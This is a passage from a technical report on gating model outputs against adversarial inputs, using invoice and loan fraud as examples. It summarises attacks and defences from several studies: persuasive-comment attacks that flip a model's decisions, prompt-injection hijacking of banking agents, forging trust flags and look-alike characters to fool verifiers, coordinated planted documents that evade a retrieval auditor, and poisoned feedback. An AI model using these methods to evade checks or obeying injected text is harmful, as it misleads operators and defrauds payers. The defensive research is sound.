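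SelectiveNet's reported error rate rose from 0.02% on ordinary letters to 76.8% on the attacked set. Half of that set was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes, so the 76.8% presumably covers only the attacked copies. A simple method related to Rejectron learns to tell training images from test images and rejects those that are clearly from the test set. It kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low.

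A business that pays invoices in weekly runs could compare each batch with the training data before releasing it, but a lender that answers applicants within minutes could do so only afterwards. Either check could also lead to rejections because of honest changes. If a large supplier adopts a new invoice template, for example, its invoices form a cluster that isn't in the training data, much as a set of copied forgeries would.

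Even with enough data, Rejectron can't guarantee that released values are true. Its proof assumes that the right answer is a fixed function of the input. This is reasonable if the task is to read what the page says, but it fails if the task is to find out what is true, because an honest invoice and a forged one can be identical, so no classifier can always be right.

### Guarantees against small changes

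Another group of methods assumes that the attacker starts with an honest input and may change it only slightly. For images, the total change to the pixels must usually stay below a set limit. The right answer stays the same, and a robust classifier should either give that answer or reject the altered image.

Before 2023, studies of this problem usually did not penalize a method for rejecting an altered image. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could hide a tendency to reject images after very small changes. One earlier method rejected only 1.8% of unaltered handwritten digits and scored well by the usual measure against attacks of up to 0.4 on the paper's scale. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less made the method reject the image. An attacker who wanted to block correct outputs could have used these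 changes to send nearly every image to review.

Chen and colleagues therefore assigned rejection a loss that depends on the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered image has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and the loss never rises as the change grows. If r is the size of the change and B is the attacker's budget, one version of the loss is (1 − r/B)ᵗ, where t sets how quickly it falls. Another version is 1 up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 beyond it. For each image, the attacker picks the change that produces the largest loss, through either a wrong answer or a rejection, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

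They also proved that rejection can help under this stricter accounting. A builder can make any two-class classifier reject images close to the boundary between the classes. Suppose the rejected zone extends a quarter of the attacker's budget from the boundary, and rejections count as errors only for changes of up to a quarter of the budget. The new classifier's error rate is then no higher than the original's would be against an attacker with three-quarters of the budget. If rejections also count as errors for larger changes, that advantage can disappear. Their training method, based on this idea, reduced total robust loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

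*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that making a classifier harder to fool can make its gate worse. It compared many forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. Several forms raised accuracy on attacked images but made the model's uncertainty a poorer guide to its mistakes, so the remaining errors were more likely to look confident and pass the gate. In this report's terms, raw accuracy rose while the gap between s and m shrank.

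Their alternative, evidential adversarial training, has the model assign an amount of evidence to each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. In a three-class example, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 gives 75%, 17% and 8%. With no evidence, each class gets a third. The gate rejects an image when its probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, the software searches for the small change to an image that shifts the evidence most, then adjusts the model to reduce that shift. On CIFAR-10, averaged over clean and attacked images, this training gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods.

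Sournac and colleagues proved that if an attack changes log(evidence + 1) by at most ρ for every class, it can't change any class's probability by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), or about 22% when ρ is 0.1. But training tends to keep ρ small only for the attacks it uses. It doesn't bound ρ for every possible attack, so the result gives a reason to expect robustness but doesn't certify that a deployed gate is robust.

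These methods could help if someone altered the pixels of a genuine invoice so that people still saw a 1 but the extractor read a 7. A forger who replaces the 1 with a printed 7 violates both assumptions, because the change can be as large as the forger likes and 7 is now the correct reading of the page.

Attackers trying to mislead a classifier may not bother with tiny changes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of illicit online images in which spammers avoided detection with obvious alterations, such as large coloured rectangles.

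### Learning from feedback

A gate can also adjust its threshold as it learns which released outputs were wrong. Lee and colleagues developed a method called ExAUL that does this with no assumption that future inputs resemble past ones. For each question, it works in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a question, knowing everything that has happened so far but not the threshold the software is about to pick.
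2. The software picks a threshold at random, favouring those that have worked well, and releases the model's answer if its confidence score reaches the threshold.
3. If it releases the answer, it receives a report of whether the answer was right.
4. It updates its preferences among the thresholds, with a small penalty for withholding an answer and a much larger one for releasing a wrong one.

One report provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 turns out to be wrong, every threshold of 0.8 or lower would have released the same error, so the software can count the error against all of them. It can therefore learn almost as quickly as if it had been given the right answer to every question.

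The guarantee limits how far selective risk over the whole stream can exceed the target. The permitted excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. For example, if a gate with a 5% target chooses among 1,000 thresholds and releases 80% of its outputs, the published formula gives an upper limit on selective risk, at 95% confidence, of about 14% after 30,000 questions and 6.6% after a million.

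The method performed better than that in a test where GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions from an attacking language model. The attacker first asked only hard questions, which made the software withhold more answers. It then mixed hard questions that GPT-5.4 answered too confidently with easy ones that it answered with too little confidence. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when the model answered everything.

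An average error rate over the stream can still hide a high rate for one group. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from an easier and a harder collection, again with a 10% target. The error rate among released answers was 5% to 7% on the easier collection and 16% to 21% on the harder one. A document gate could meet its overall target while releasing most of the forgeries if honest documents greatly outnumbered them. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, regardless of how serious they are.

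The feedback is the hardest part to supply for documents. In the tests on collections of questions, a smaller language model gave this feedback by judging each answer against a reference answer, and it agreed with human judges about 92% of the time. The remaining disagreement, roughly 8%, is nearly as large as the error targets. The reported risk is the share of answers that this feedback marked wrong, so mistakes in the feedback affect both the learning and the measurement.

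A payer has no reference answer for a forged invoice. It may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks to be paid, perhaps months after the gate released the value, and until then the release looks correct. ExAUL needs a report on the released value before the next decision, and human review of withheld documents doesn't provide one. If the people who submit the documents also supply the reports, a forger can report that the false value is correct, and the gate will keep the reported error rate near its target while the true rate rises.

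## Which checks still work against an attacker who knows them?

A gate that learns from feedback fails when forgers supply the feedback, and a checksum fails when a fraudster submits their own valid account number. In both cases the attacker supplies the information the check relies on. So a check should resist an attacker to the extent that it uses information the attacker can't supply or change, even if they can read it. Fujiyama and Shamim's results on security software fit this principle, because the rules that withstood forgery all relied on something outside the attacker's control.

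### An invoice and the supplier record

Suppose a fraudster sends a company an invoice in the name of a regular supplier, but with the fraudster's own bank account on it. The account number has valid check digits and the totals add up. But the account doesn't match the one in the company's own supplier record, so the gate holds the invoice. A clerk then phones the supplier, using the number in that record, and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks.

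Knowing about this check doesn't help the fraudster much. An invoice with the supplier's real account number would pass, but the money would go to the supplier. To get paid, the fraudster has to change the record or control the phone call.

The check also delays some legitimate invoices, because suppliers sometimes change banks. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices in a month, 5 with forged account numbers and 20 with genuine new ones. The gate holds all 25 until somebody has made the calls, which delays about 2% of the legitimate invoices.

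It fails in several situations:

- The fraudster has already got the record changed, perhaps with an earlier email announcing new bank details. The invoice then matches.
- The clerk calls the number printed on the invoice.
- The fraudster controls the known contact's phone or mailbox, or works for the company and can edit the record.
- The supplier is new, so the company has no record to compare.
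- The real supplier inflates the amount. The account number is right, so the comparison finds nothing wrong.

An independent record protects only the fields it contains. To check the amount, the company would need something like a purchase order and a delivery record, both written by its own staff.

### Deciding without the attacker's text

A more drastic defence removes the attacker's text before the model decides. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested this on models that answer only with a probability, a score or an option from a list. They mainly tested a commercial model called Jev. In their setting, software adds outsiders' comments, such as customers' replies on a support ticket, to the case record and labels them as external.

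The LEVER attack adds comments that contain no new facts but argue for a wrong reading of the existing ones. In one test, a sarcastic review described its subject as "best enjoyed by frat boys", and LEVER added two comments presenting this as praise. Jev's rating rose from 0.50 to 2.01 on a scale of 0 to 4. LEVER changed 75 of the 216 decisions it attacked, all of which Jev had originally got right.

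The defence, called the Provenance Gate, uses the labels that show who wrote each entry:

1. The model decides the case from the record and any entries by authorised people, such as a designated reviewer. This is the decision that the gate returns.
2. If the outsiders' comments would change that decision, the gate holds the change and reports it.
3. If the authorised entries themselves changed the decision, the model also says whether they altered the facts or reinterpreted the rule. The case goes to a person unless the model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the rule is unchanged.

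Wang and colleagues compared this with four prompt defences, which use wording or markers to tell the model how to treat the comments, and with two other filters. They first replayed the 75 successful attacks. Then, on about 60 of the cases, they used LEVER to search for new comments against each defence except the Provenance Gate.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in attack success after adapting |
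|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the comments | 55% | 30% |
| Put markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| Replace every space in the comments with a marker | 49% | 24% |
| Repeat the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Hold low-confidence decisions | 64% | 38% |
| Discard comments that seem to reinterpret the rule | 65% | 62% |
| Provenance Gate | 100% | not tested |

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting every comment would have worked about as well. The replayed cases had no authorised entries, so the gate sent one borderline case to a person and otherwise returned the decision Jev had made before the comments arrived.

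Wang and colleagues offer a proof, rather than an adaptive test, that the gate's output can't depend on what outsiders write. The proof assumes that the labels are right and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Under those assumptions it is convincing, because the model never sees the outsiders' comments when it makes the decision that counts. It doesn't cover unlabelled text that an attacker inserts into the record, or entries an attacker makes from an authorised person's account.

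The harder test is whether the gate still lets legitimate changes through. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact. The gate held none of these changes on Jev, but it wrongly held 45.5% on the smallest of the six models, which often misclassified a change of fact as a change of rule. The samples are small, so even if all 18 changes counted for Jev, holding none would be compatible with a true rate of wrongful holds of about 15%.

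The gate also holds a change when an outsider's comment points out a real mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest sending such comments through an authorised reviewer, but they didn't measure how many the reviewer would have to handle. By comparison, a check that held low-confidence decisions withheld 26% of Jev's correct decisions when there was no attack.

This defence suits decisions that can be made from the trusted record alone. An insurer could use it to stop a claimant's covering letter from influencing how a model classifies an assessor's report. But when the task is to extract a total from an invoice, the attacker may have written the whole invoice. The gate can then either treat the invoice as trusted, which lets the attacker control the decision, or remove it, which leaves the model with nothing to read.

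### Requiring evidence before an action

Another approach lets the model read the attacker's document but requires other evidence before the model acts on it. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built such a gate for AI agents that read web pages and documents and then click, send email or extract data. For each type of action, the designer lists the facts that must be true. Sending an email, for example, requires a trusted recipient, text that reflects the user's intent and an attachment the user is allowed to send.

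Separate verifiers check these facts and issue certificates. The model that proposes an action can't certify it. Each certificate has eight fields:

- the type of fact, such as text in a region or the value of a document field
- the value itself
- the region of the page where the verifier found it
- the source
- the verifier that issued the certificate
- the verifier's confidence
- the time
- a trust label

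In the paper's example, character-recognition software finds the words "Pay Vendor A" on a page and certifies them with a confidence of 0.93 and an "untrusted" label. The certificate is evidence that the words are on the page, but it doesn't authorise a payment. Trust has to come from the user's instruction, browser or operating system data about where the content came from, or a list of approved sites kept outside the page.

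That list helped when the attacker's text was plausible. In one kind of test, the user asked to pay a bill at a site with a convincing name that wasn't on the list. A language model acting as a security judge allowed 4 of 6 such payments, reasoning that the user had asked for them. The certificate gate blocked all 6. It would presumably also have blocked a legitimate payment to a new biller whose site wasn't listed yet.

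Zhang and colleagues attacked the verifiers directly. In each attack, they tried to make a verifier issue a trusted certificate for something untrue. The gate initially let through 15% of 1,500 attacks. They then made four fixes:

- compare a page's claims about its origin with independent information
- detect characters that look alike but have different codes
- check the page's accessibility tree, the description that screen readers use, against the page's code
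- compare images of the text to find look-alikes that the character codes don't reveal

With the fixes in place, none of 1,700 attacks got through the gate, but the verifiers' average error rate fell only from 47% to 24%. The attacks came in 17 types, each tried 100 times, and each type fooled its verifier either every time or never. The fixes reduced the number of types that fooled their verifier from eight to four. The remaining four all targeted the accessibility tree, by faking a trust flag, an element's role or its name. The gate blocked them only because it also used other verifiers, which the attacks didn't fool.

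The gate also depends on the designer's list of required facts. Zhang and colleagues require a field's value to be visible in the stated region of a document before an agent extracts it. A forged amount meets that requirement, so the gate would allow the extraction and could stop the fraud only at a later step, such as the payment. Lists can also have gaps. When GPT-5.4 wrote requirements for 12 new tools, it exactly matched only 46% of the 50 conditions experts had specified. Further attacks and an expert's review filled the gaps.

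In tests with a live browser, the gate allowed none of 85 unsafe actions. It deferred 5 of 35 honest ones (14%) to the user because it couldn't verify the sites. In a separate test on 200 constructed tasks, it completed all 60 honest ones and allowed none of the 140 unsafe ones. A simulated adaptive attacker changed its wording or strategy after each rejection, for up to five retries, but never got an unsafe action through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might use methods the simulation lacks.

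### Support from other documents

When nobody keeps an independent record, a gate can check whether other documents support a claim. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system that answers questions from retrieved texts, some of which an attacker had planted. Four components handle each question. The first extracts short factual claims from the documents. The second, an auditor, compares claims from different documents. The third decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, and the fourth writes the answer from those claims without seeing the documents.

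The auditor gives each claim a risk score,

R = I × (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65 and certifies those that score 0.45 or less. For example, a false claim with an I of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. If half of the related claims agree with it, the score falls to 0.45 and the auditor certifies it.

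With the defence, attacks succeeded on 2.1% of 241 questions, compared with 27.5% without it. Yu and colleagues warn that the 2.1% is a lower bound. On average, the system retrieved 151 planted documents per collection of questions, but the reader, its first component, extracted claims from only 42 of them. The other 109 never reached the auditor, so they did not test it. A better reader might extract more of the false claims along with more of the true ones.

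In the published counts for all five collections, 210 false claims reached the auditor and it passed 33, so its own m was about 16%. The overall success rate also depends on which questions are sampled. On one collection of scientific claims, the rate was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

Yu and colleagues also tested the auditor against attackers who knew how it worked. The most effective method planted several documents that supported each other and got 70.3% of the false claims past the audit. The auditor treats agreement between documents as independent evidence, but it isn't independent if one person wrote them all. In the same way, a loan applicant's forged payslip, bank statement and employer's letter can support each other without being independent evidence.

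Adding a check against the language model's general knowledge reduced the success rate of these coordinated attacks on scientific claims from 46.9% to 26.5%. This fits the principle, because an attacker can't easily change what a model learned in training. But a model's general knowledge doesn't include what a company owes its suppliers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the system needs outside evidence, such as verified databases, information about who published each document, or digital signatures.

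The system refused to answer 40% of questions even when there was no attack, and 60% in the collection where answers required facts from several documents. But the answers it did give were more accurate. In the three collections where Yu and colleagues measured this, 78% to 86% of them were right, compared with 46% to 67% for the undefended system, which answered everything.

### Rendering a document before reading it

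Rendering turns a document's text into an image before the model reads it. It can protect against two things, depending on what the software renders.

If the software gives the model an image of the page as a person would see it, the model no longer receives hidden rows or an invisible text layer, so it reads the same content a reviewer sees. A false amount in ordinary print remains because it is part of the visible page.

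In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) converted all text from untrusted sources into images, without filtering it, to make models less likely to obey instructions in it. Words hidden in the original file would still appear in the image if the software had extracted them. When six models were given one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often, although they could read both.

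They then tested the defence against adaptive attackers. Two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, looked for instructions that would hijack an agent doing banking tasks. The table shows how often at least one of their attacks succeeded.

| Model | Text | Rendered as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
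| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering nearly eliminated the problem for one model and did almost nothing for another, so an operator would have to test it on the model they use. The benefit may also disappear as models change. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

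Unlike the other defences, rendering doesn't withhold any outputs, but it causes more reading mistakes. On 100 programming tasks, where an edit must match the existing code character for character, the success rate fell by 9 to 10 points for two of three models and stayed the same for the third. Account numbers need the same precision, although their check digits would catch most misreadings.

This kind of rendering would change little for many document gates. A scan or photograph of an invoice is already an image, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues say their method offers no protection there. Rendering also can't stop a forgery that contains no instructions, because the model is supposed to read the amount and does so correctly.

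### Requiring several validators to agree

Accepting an output that passes either of two validators helps an attacker, so an operator may require both. Requiring both reduces m only if the validators fail on different outputs.

Suppose each of two validators passes 30% of wrong outputs. If their failures are independent, both pass a wrong output 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same outputs, both pass a wrong output 30% of the time, and the second validator adds nothing. If they never fail on the same output, together they catch every error.

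Requiring an output to pass both validators also reduces s, because either one can reject a correct output. In this invented example, an extractor gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and each validator passes 95% of correct outputs. Their wrongful rejections are independent, so about 90% of correct outputs pass both.

| Arrangement | Correct, released | Wrong, released | Accepted accuracy | Correct, withheld |
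|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 855 | 30 | 96.6% | 45 |
| Both, independent failures | 812 | 9 | 98.9% | 88 |
| Both, fully shared failures | 812 | 30 | 96.4% | 88 |

If the two validators miss wrong outputs independently, adding the second removes 21 wrong outputs and withholds 43 more correct ones. If both miss the same wrong outputs, the second still withholds those 43 correct outputs but removes no wrong ones, so accepted accuracy is slightly lower than with one validator. If an attacker had written all 100 wrong outputs to satisfy both validators, accepted accuracy would be 89.0%, below the raw accuracy of 90%.

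Zhang, Zheng and Yang analyze the independent case, multiplying the verifiers' error rates to get an upper limit on the whole gate's error rate. They assume only that each pair of verifiers is independent, which is enough for two verifiers. With three or more, the limit requires all of them to be jointly independent. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the limit is too low when an attacker controls the material that several verifiers read.

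In their tests, the protection from requiring two verifiers to agree depended on how well each one resisted attack alone. With the fixes in place, all 300 attacks on two verifiers at once failed when the attacks combined methods that each verifier could already resist. When the researchers combined a fake trust flag with look-alike characters and switched off the image comparison, all 100 attempts succeeded. Each verifier alone failed every time against its part of that attack, so requiring both to agree gave no protection.

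A second model can share failures with the first even if it is trained to catch attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested such a verifier on three collections of photographs and house numbers. It started as a copy of the image classifier and was trained to recognise altered images that fooled the original. It withheld about 5% of unaltered images. The attackers knew both models in full and looked for small changes that would fool the classifier and pass the verifier. When the attacks used the same limit on changes as the verifier's training, 51% to 58% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier. With a different kind of limit, the share ranged from 38% to 96%, depending on the collection.

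These models are image classifiers, not document extractors, but both could use only the attacker's image. An operator choosing a second validator should therefore ask who can write the information it uses. Suppose a company receives 100 forged invoices with false bank details, and all of them pass its checksum and arithmetic checks. A third check on the invoice's own contents could also pass all 100. A comparison with the supplier record would pass only those where the fraudster had managed to change the record first. If the fraudster had done this for two of the invoices, requiring every check to pass would reduce m for these invoices from 100% to 2%, but the company would also have to hold honest invoices from suppliers that had changed banks.
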